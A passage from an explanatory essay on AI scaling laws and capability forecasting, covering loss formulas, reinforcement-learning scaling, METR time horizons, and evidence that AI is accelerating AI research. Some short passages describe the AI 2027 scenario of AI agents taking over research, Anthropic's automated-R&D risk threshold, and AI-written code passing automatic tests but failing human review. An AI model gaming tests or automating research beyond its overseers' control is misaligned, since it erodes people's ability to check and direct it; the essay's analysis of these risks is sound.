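The irreducible loss is an obvious candidate, though it is large, making up most of the loss even in modest models. It is hard to see because adding a constant to a power law bends the line on a logarithmic chart only gradually. Suppose the re-fitted formula is exactly right, models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and a forecaster who doesn't know about *E* draws a pure power law through the losses at 10^19 and 10^21 operations.

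| Compute (operations) | Loss with *E* | Pure power law | Error | *E* as share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 0 | 62% |
| 10^20 | 2.55 | 2.60 | +2% | 71% |
| 10^21 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 0 | 79% |
| 10^23 | 2.03 | 1.82 | −11% | 89% |
| 10^25 | 1.91 | 1.43 | −25% | 95% |
| 10^27 | 1.86 | 1.13 | −39% | 98% |

Within the fitted range, the power law's error is at most about 2 percent, which is easy to mistake for noise. By 10^23 operations, it predicts a loss too low for any model to achieve. Its exponent is −0.052, close to the −0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured on other data. Pearce and Song also cite the missing *E* as one reason the 2020 exponent for compute was so low.

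A formula that includes *E* already allows for this flattening, so the flattening causes forecasting errors mainly when forecasters leave *E* out or estimate it badly. Besiroglu and colleagues give *E* a standard error of 0.03. At 5 × 10^26 operations, about what Grok 4 took, the formula predicts a loss only 0.05 above *E*, which is not much larger than that standard error. *E* also depends on the text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula to a different collection of web pages and got an *E* of about 1.87.

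Repeated data resembles leakage more closely. The 2022 formula assumes that every token is new. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced *D* with an effective amount of data:

effective data = *U* × (1 + *r* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*r*)))

Here *U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of times the model sees them again after the first pass, and *r* is a fitted constant. With an illustrative *r* of 15, four passes through a text are worth 3.7 times as much as one, so repeating text seems almost as good as adding new text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much as one, and forty are worth 14.9 times as much, with an upper limit of 16 times however many passes are made.

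Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on most of the data only once, so their results contain almost no information about *r*. A forecaster who extends their formula past the supply of fresh text is relying on a part of the curve that those experiments did not test. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula with a separate penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its data instead of learning from it. This penalty matters only when training goes past a single pass through the data.

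The formula has no term for training instability. Researchers fit scaling laws to runs that finished properly with well-chosen settings. Besiroglu and colleagues left five models out of their main fit because those models had losses up to 70 percent higher than others with similar compute. All five were trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, but the reason for the high losses is unclear. Leaving them out was reasonable, and including them would not have changed the main conclusion. But the resulting law only predicts the loss for a given amount of compute when training goes well, and does not estimate how likely that is.

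The formula may also have the wrong shape. It adds the penalty for a small model to the penalty for limited data, as if neither affected the other. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the two do interact: enlarging both together helps more than the separate gains imply. They added one constant, *k*:

loss = (*A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*)^*k* + *E*

When *k* is 1, this is the 2022 formula. They fitted both versions to 134 training runs of their own, holding some out for testing. Inside the fitted range, the 2022 formula was off by 0.8 percent on average. On three runs with about ten times the compute of the largest run in the grid, it was off by 5.2 percent, and the version with *k* was off by 0.7 percent. On a second set of runs, the errors in distant extrapolation were 2.5 percent for the 2022 formula and 2.3 percent for the version with *k*, so adding one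 constant does not reliably solve the problem.

The 5 percent error was as large as the effect a forecaster would be trying to predict. At the size of those three runs, about 10^22 operations, the re-fitted formula predicts that ten times more compute would lower the loss by 5 percent.

### Curves that bend

Scaling curves sometimes change slope altogether. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their own results and left it for later work. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for such curves. With one bend it is

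*y* = *E* + *b* × *x*^(−*c*) × (1 + (*x*/*d*)^(1/*f*))^(−*g* × *f*)

Here *y* is the error and *x* is whatever the developer is increasing, such as compute. The curve starts with slope *c*, bends around the point *d*, and continues with slope *c* + *g*. A small *f* makes the bend sharp. Compared with four simpler formulas, this one gave the most accurate extrapolations on 69 percent of a set of image tasks and 75 percent of a set of language tasks. It can also describe cases where performance gets worse before improving again.

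The same formula shows why a bend can come without warning. For example, a fairly sharp bend might have *f* at 0.25 and flatten the slope by 0.1. At a tenth of the compute where the bend lies, it would change the part of the error above *E* by 0.00025 percent, which no experiment could detect. At ten times the bend's compute, it would make that part 26 percent larger than the old line predicts. Engineers could separately measure the steady growth of leakage, but a sharp bend in a scaling curve has no measurable effect until a model's compute is close to it.

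More flexible formulas therefore help mostly with bends that have already begun. They also have more constants to estimate. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough bends, their formula can fit any smooth curve. A good fit is therefore weak evidence, so they tested the formula's predictions on larger models left out of the fit. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that even good formulas of this kind give uncertain extrapolations, and criticises the usual practice of publishing a single curve. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), describing how loss fell with compute required two power laws plus a floor.

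Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, ran the most direct test of the 2022 formula on its original data. The formula described all the runs well, including the largest, when it was fitted to the full set. It did noticeably worse when it was fitted only to runs that used less compute and then tested on runs with up to 50 times as much, and its errors grew as the gap widened. Li and Maddison's own model, which simulates a simplified version of training, extrapolated well to runs with up to 1,000 times the compute. But the largest run in that experiment took about 6 × 10^19 operations, and training Grok 4 took about 8 million times as many. Developers can test their own scaling laws on larger runs but publish few of the results.

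### Lower loss and better models

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not predict what the model can do. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss might hide large changes in capability. For example, by the re-fitted formula, Chinchilla's loss should have been about 1.3 percent lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

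Compounding errors explain part of this. A model that gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without error in 37 percent of attempts. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds in 90 percent. A small improvement in prediction can therefore turn an unreliable tool into a useful one, though it may change little if the model still fails nearly every attempt or already passes nearly all of them.

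Researchers usually convert loss into a score on a particular test with an S-shaped curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that they have to fit a new curve for each test. A forecast of the score from compute then needs two fitted curves, one from compute to loss and another from loss to score, and inherits the errors of both. The paper instead describes a neural network trained to predict scores directly, whose predictions carried over better to new kinds of model.

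Developers also deliberately accept a higher loss than they could achieve. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers train small models on far more data than the rule prescribes, because small models are cheaper to use. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size could train on four times the data with the same compute. By the re-fitted formula, its loss would be only 1 percent higher, and each answer would take about a quarter of the computation. A forecaster who tracked only loss would count the smaller model as worse.

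Buyers of the Pentium 4 faced a similar gap between clock speed and performance, and their programs usually ran slower than they had expected. Language models, by contrast, have often been more useful than their accuracy at predicting text would suggest. Post-training, for example by reinforcement learning, can make a model much more useful without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and it has its own scaling curves.

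### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. The score is usually the share of problems solved, which cannot exceed 100 percent, so a power law cannot describe it for long. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

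share of possible gain = 1 / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*s*)

*C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *C*mid is the amount that gives half the possible gain, and *s* sets the steepness of the curve. The possible gain is the distance from the starting score to a ceiling, which is also a fitted parameter.

In their preferred method, *s* was about 2. At that value, a run goes from 10 to 90 percent of its possible gain while compute rises only ninefold. Well before the midpoint, doubling the compute nearly quadruples the gain, and the ceiling has almost no effect on the results. Extrapolating from that early stretch would produce badly wrong forecasts within a tenfold increase in compute.

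Khatri and colleagues avoided this by fitting further along the curve. They used the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) of a run to predict its performance at 100,000, and the result closely matched their prediction. This is good evidence for extrapolating by a factor of two. They also found that some training methods became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours. With small batches of problems, scores on outside tests could stop improving while scores on problems held out from the training data kept rising.

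The ceiling on performance from reinforcement learning depends on the method. For one basic training method, using more exact arithmetic in one part of the model raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent of problems solved. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, and a larger model passed the smaller one's final score with a sixth of the compute. A flattening curve in reinforcement learning is weaker evidence of a lasting limit than flattening clock speed was, because developers know several ways to raise the ceiling.

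In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used fitted curves to forecast performance later in training, with mixed success. The accuracy of the forecasts depended on the mix of training problems and on the subject tested. Whether the training appears to help can also depend on how many attempts the model gets. After reinforcement learning, models often solved more problems on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries.

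A model that solves a hard problem in 0.2 percent of attempts has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training removes the rare approach that worked, the single-attempt score barely changes, but the problem no longer counts as solved in the 1,024-attempt score. Forecasters could use the same training run to argue for progress or for decline, depending on which score they chose. On one planning task, training instead raised both scores, from 3.8 to 9.9 percent of problems solved with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024.

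### Compute spent on answering

Developers can also use more compute on each answer by letting a model reason for longer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord compared this with using more compute for reinforcement learning, based on charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models. Raising the score on AIME, a school mathematics competition, from 20 to 80 percent took about 100 times more compute at answering time or 10,000 times more in reinforcement learning.

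*How well does RL scale*, an online version of the essay, checks the second slope against a later chart. The chart covers three orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning compute for OpenAI's o1 and one more for its successor, o3. Over all four, the score rose from about 26 to 88 percent, or 15.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. Both slopes come from the steep middle of an S-shaped curve on a test capped at 100 percent, so neither can continue far.

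Ord argued that developers could increase reinforcement learning so much only because it started from a very low base. For example, Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero spent 3.75 percent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on its earlier training. Once reinforcement learning is no longer so small, most further gains would have to come from longer answers, which cost more every time someone uses the model.

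Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the cost of reaching any given ability level falls fast, and that there is little data behind the reinforcement learning slope. Both points are fair, since falling prices can offset the cost of longer answers, and two charts for one competition cannot establish a law. But Ord's slope would have to be very wrong for a ten-thousandfold increase to look repeatable.

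Here too, the trend over time could break while the scaling law held. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI expected the rapid growth in compute for reinforcement learning to slow to about fourfold a year. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points to a test score, a tenfold increase every four months adds 45 points a year, provided the test has that much room left. A fourfold increase over a year adds 9. The scaling law would be the same at both growth rates, but a plot of scores against date would show an abrupt slowdown.

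### Derived rules and fitted ones

Dennard scaling was derived from the physics of a transistor, and engineers could check each of its stated conditions separately. The 1974 paper already identified the condition that would later fail. When threshold and supply voltages stopped falling on schedule, engineers could use the rule to predict, before building new chips, that they would run hotter.

AI scaling laws are mostly curves fitted to data. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the general form of theirs by splitting the loss into a part no predictor could avoid, a part due to limited model size, and a part due to limited training. But theory was little help in predicting the numbers. It suggested exponents of about 0.5 for simple networks and idealised training, whereas they measured 0.34 and 0.28.

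Li and Maddison summarise a family of models based on linear regression, a much simpler prediction method than a neural network. If the data contain very many patterns whose importance declines as a power law, a larger model can capture more of them and longer training lets it learn more of them. Both penalties in the 2022 formula follow from this. The theory also has a term for random noise in training, which the formula leaves out. This would explain why the formula cannot predict the effect of batch size, the amount of data a model processes between updates.

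*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) bases its derivation on measurable properties of text. Its experiments cover relationships across a few tens of tokens, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and read more than 100,000 at a time. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that scaling laws are not necessarily universal and that even their functional form may be an artefact of how researchers fit them. There are now plausible reasons to expect something like a power law, but no derivation establishes the scale at which it would stop holding for a leading model.

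A derived rule gives better warning because a forecaster can check whether its conditions still hold instead of waiting for its predictions to fail, though Intel's executives had that warning and still projected 10 GHz. A fitted law has the practical advantage that a developer can test it on a model a tenth of the size before paying for the full one, which nobody could do for a 65 nm Pentium 4 in 2001.

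Developers can also rely on a scaling law only under the conditions in which it was fitted. The 2022 formula came from models that shared one basic design, used well-chosen settings, and trained mostly on fresh text in a stable mixture. A developer who starts repeating data, or moves most of the compute into reinforcement learning, needs new measurements, even if every earlier model matched the curve.

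## How have extrapolations of AI capability turned out?

Since 2020, forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI capability, but most of the largest errors were underestimates. Intel's clock speed forecasts were also too low until 2000, and its next one was far too high. It is therefore more useful to know why each forecast missed than to count how many were too high or too low.

### How METR measures time horizon

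Extrapolating AI capability requires a scale to measure it on. Most test scores don't work for long, because models now get close to 100 percent within a few years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead uses time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, where length is how long the task takes skilled people.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 automatically scored tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97 are software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours, and seven are research engineering problems that take eight hours each. A typical one-hour task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples.

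To find out how long the tasks take, METR had professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of them, for a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks that nobody had timed, researchers estimated the length. Each AI model then tries each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

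Here *t* is the task's length, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the length at which the chance of success is 50 percent. Kwa and colleagues also calculated the length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time, which was four to six times shorter than the time horizon. A *β* of 0.86 gives a fivefold gap. The table uses that *β* and the 110-minute horizon they found for OpenAI's o3.

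| Time a person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 22 minutes | 80% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 22% |
| 40 hours | 7% |

A model's two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The model's even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks close to that length and always failed another third.

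### Growth since March 2025

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and o3 reached 110 minutes in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240). If that rate continued, the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Errors in the horizon's level affect this forecast less than errors in its growth rate. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the dates would be 3.3 doublings later, or less than two years.

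The next table extends o3's horizon at two growth rates. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's from August 2025, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and they put o3's horizon at 92 minutes instead of 110. The figures for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | Doubling every 207 days (hours) | Doubling every 131 days (hours) | Measured (hours) |
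|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3.2 | 5.0 | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.1 | 7.3 | about 12 |

GPT-5's time horizon was almost exactly on the seven-month doubling line. Six months later, Opus 4.6's was about three times the line's value of 4.1 hours. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the low end is above the line.

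So growth sped up, and the change probably began in 2024. Epoch AI found that its own capability index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, and METR's series 40 percent faster that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. These measures are not independent, since they cover many of the same models and mostly the same kinds of task.

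The size of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. When METR (2026) replaced some of its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Changing the tasks alone therefore shortened the estimate by a fifth, although it made almost no difference to the estimate for the whole period since 2019.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how sensitive the trend is to the human task timings, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A bias could remain if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most able people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and also change the growth rate.

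METR is also running out of hard tasks. In May 2026 it added a warning that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to time. Three attempts at each of 20 month-long tasks would take about 10,000 hours of professional work, four times as much as the original study used. Anyone could read a Pentium 4's clock speed exactly, however high it went, but time horizon gets harder to measure as it grows, so a forecaster could easily mistake the benchmark's limit for a slowdown in AI progress.

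Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the measurement problem in the title of METR's 20 November 2026 update, which describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as rising fast but "getting harder to measure". The update added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially. That makes it unlikely that growth has so far slowed as it did for clock speeds after 2002, at least on verifiable tasks.

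### Forecasts and results

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast when AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* used the human brain and its evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system. She then projected when a developer could afford that much compute, based on assumptions about developers' spending, falling compute prices and improving algorithmic efficiency. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

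Cotra's main forecast is not due for decades, but its inputs can already be checked. She expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost about $1 billion, which is within a factor of two of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. She was much further off on algorithmic efficiency. She expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, which is an improvement of about 1.3 times a year, while later estimates range from two to six times a year. The writer Scott Alexander, who later reviewed the report, considered this input the main source of error. Only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra was writing, and its figure was too low.

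The wait for a given capability depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Suppose a developer needs 10 billion times more effective compute, and the amount of compute it can afford doubles every year. The wait is 24 years if efficiency improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, but 13 years if it improves by a factor of 3.

A less charitable explanation is that a model with this many adjustable inputs tends to drift towards an answer that sounds respectable. Cotra's 2022 revision changed several inputs, so efficiency was not the only one that could be adjusted. The forecast looks too slow under either explanation, but this one is hard to test, and the shortage of studies explains the error well enough without it.

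In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on several benchmarks. The best model at the time scored 7 percent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected 13 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by 2025. The best score in June 2022 was 50 percent, about three years earlier than they had expected. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, where they expected 57 percent and the result was 68. But they overestimated how well image classifiers would resist pictures designed to mislead them.

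The forecasters underestimated progress on MATH because they assumed existing methods would keep improving gradually. Google instead combined several changes in one model, Minerva, which was trained on mathematical text, wrote out its working and took a majority vote over many attempts. That kind of jump resembles the Pentium 4's one-time gain from a longer pipeline.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It is a month-by-month scenario in which AI agents take over coding at a leading laboratory in early 2027 and AI research soon afterwards. One of its early milestones was a score of 85 percent by August 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Commenters under tdo's post put the best score at 64 percent when the scenario came out and at 75 percent that August, so models had made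 about half the expected gain. The scenario's fastest curve also put the 80 percent time horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August, so the horizon would have had to double more than three times in under five months.

Progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as *AI 2027* had forecast, according to its authors' grading of the measurable predictions. They had already built a new model that placed the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier one did, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. In 2026 they moved the date earlier. The scenario's most important predictions are for 2027 and can't be scored yet.

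Cotra, who now works at METR, made a simpler forecast in January 2026, when the best time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised that to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6, she called the forecast "much too conservative". She had given too much weight to the years before 2024.

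Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had found the arguments for very fast progress fairly compelling and had thought AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The horizon was a little over two hours, because larger reinforcement learning runs had brought steady gains and no big jump. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt then expected AI research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR later estimated a speedup of about 2 times.

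The recent growth rate would have been the best predictor of time horizon. Using only models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of 143 days, close to METR's later estimate of 131 days. But they had few models to work with, and the same method would have failed in 2002, when journalists mistook a one-time gain from NetBurst's redesign for a faster trend.

### Can AI speed up AI research?

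The forecasts above disagree most about feedback. If AI systems help improve AI, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, and the trend would bend upward. Intel had only a weak form of this feedback. Its engineers designed chips with software that ran on earlier chips, but people still had to invent new transistors, and design work could not have changed the temperature that sets subthreshold leakage.

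The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. They also held about fifteen interviews, and METR took no payment for the work.

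The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

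METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The doubling is therefore a serious estimate by a well-placed observer, while the 80 percent figure is closer to an informed guess.

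A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from compute and better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply the whole increase. With compute growing 5-fold a year and efficiency 6-fold, doubling the combined rate on a logarithmic scale requires methods to improve 2.9 times as fast.

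Better methods in turn come from researchers' work and from the compute they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

pace of new methods ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by a factor of 2.9 squared, or about 8.4. Cotra's own range is a factor of four to nine, which she raises to about ten because good ideas get harder to find and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. Anthropic's staff estimate their speed-up at about twelvefold.

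Self-reports like that one may be unreliable. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR (2025) found that experienced developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. A less subjective estimate starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding was half of a researcher's work and the same kind of formula applies, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. METR (2026) concluded that every standard economic model it tried gave a factor of more than 2, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is a large assumption for code written by AI.

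AI looks much weaker at the more inventive parts of research. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

The two findings are compatible. The estimate for Anthropic covers the output of a whole company, in which people choose what to try and AI does much of the rest, while the evaluation-design task required the models to do the inventing. Amdahl's law applies here, as it did to multicore processors. If AI does its share of research work instantly and people do the remainder at their old speed, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to do 90 percent of the work. Cotra's estimate could therefore be right even if models invent almost nothing, as long as inventing takes no more than a tenth of researchers' time. But the speed-up would then stop near ten until models got better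 at inventing. The November update also covered only public models, whereas METR had seen data on unreleased ones at Anthropic.

A long forecast depends more on whether the acceleration compounds than on how large it is now. The next table shows three cases for a capability that first doubles in four months. Each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the same time, or 10 percent more.

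| Number of doublings | Each 10% faster (months) | Constant (months) | Each 10% slower (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| 10 | 26 | 40 | 64 |
| 20 | 35 | 80 | 229 |

After a year the three paths are barely distinguishable. In the first, the doubling times never add up to more than 40 months, however many doublings there are, so capability would mathematically become infinite in a little over three years. Something would stop the growth before then, but because the paths look so similar early on, sensible people can look at the same data and disagree by decades. As with leakage in Borkar's projection, the later figures are hard to predict from the early ones.

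Cotra's subtitle gives "superintelligence within a year" as the naive extrapolation if the acceleration compounds. A shortage of compute for experiments or the growing difficulty of finding ideas, among other things, could prevent that. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis as well. One doubling at one company can't settle the question, but it does justify giving substantial probability to a scenario with faster growth. Few technologies with a trend this well established would need such a scenario.

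Anthropic has had to make such a forecast itself. Its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research. Cotra read METR's report as evidence that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR had also reviewed the company's August risk report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

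### Tasks with checkable answers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that a program can score. Reinforcement learning also needs such tasks, so developers train models most heavily on the work that benchmarks measure best. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI's effects arrive.

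METR's November update supports the first half of that. Newsroom America reports that models designed no useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement, and designing evaluations is close to what AI researchers do. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

Kwa and colleagues had anticipated the objection in 2025 and rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at about the same rate on messier and tidier ones. If that holds generally, performance on open-ended work is only some years behind performance on tidier tasks. But a program scored every one of the tasks in the study, so the comparison covers only mildly messy work. In METR's 2025 trial, an AI agent's code often passed all the automatic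 tests but very rarely passed a person's review.

The gap between extrapolated and measured time horizons depends on whose measurements are used. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from capability scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their own internal research tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. By the same comparison, *AI 2027* was more than 100 times too high.

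A constant ratio of 33 would shift the trend by only five doublings, or 1.8 years at one doubling every 131 days. Part of the ratio may also come from differences in whose work was timed. When METR tested some of its own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's horizons are based on contractors' times. If OpenAI and Google timed their own staff, that difference could explain a good part of the ratio.

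Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either the extrapolation or *AI 2027* implied. If the two quantities grow at different rates, the lag in open-ended work would increase over time, and extending METR's line would overstate practical capability by more each year. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a growth rate, and the extrapolated horizons are not METR measurements. The growth rates are still the comparison to watch, because Kapoor and colleagues predict that the trends will diverge, while the messiness results imply that they will stay parallel.

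Revenue gives some indication of practical value, since customers rarely keep paying for a model that only scores well on benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the growth of leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. This growth makes it unlikely that the gains are confined to tests. But Todd points out that total revenue growth can accelerate even if no single company's does. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about 10 times a year and OpenAI's 3 to 4 times, so the average growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased.

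### Could time horizon be the wrong quantity?

Clock speed stopped tracking performance when chip designers raised it by reducing the work done per cycle. Time horizon could fail in a similar way, because it is useful only if progress on METR's tasks comes with progress on the work people care about. AI developers can raise time horizon by training on more tasks like METR's, and they have a commercial reason to do so because customers want software written. This training could make time horizon a worse measure of general ability even if no one is cheating.

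The 50 percent success rate is another weakness. It suits a user who can easily check the result and try again, but someone who can't check needs a model that is nearly always right. On the curve for o3, a 99 percent success rate corresponds to tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish horizons at that level because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. The 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at similar rates, so METR expects the 99 percent horizon to do the same.

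*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simple mechanism that would also tell a forecaster what has to keep improving. Suppose a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, as measured in human time. Then

chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

and time horizon is the half-life of an attempt. A 12-hour horizon means a 5.6 percent chance of failure per hour of human work, and a 167-hour horizon requires that to fall to 0.4 percent. The formula puts the 80 percent horizon at about a third of the 50 percent one, whereas Kwa and colleagues measured a quarter to a sixth, so it is only roughly right. Models that notice and repair their own mistakes would break the assumption in the favourable direction.

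The clearest difference from clock speed is that an AI system's time horizon could be infinite. This would happen if the system could do tasks of any length at least as reliably as people. The trend would have to bend upward before then. Time horizons would stop being informative long before that point, because we could infer little about which jobs a model can do from whether its horizon is one year or ten.

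The right quantity again depends on the question. A software company that can test its code automatically can reasonably plan with time horizon. For the pace of AI research, METR's direct comparison of a laboratory's progress before and after October 2025 is more relevant, though it is noisier and partly secret. For effects on the wider economy, the internal task data that Naam used, or revenue, would be better guides, though their records are shorter.
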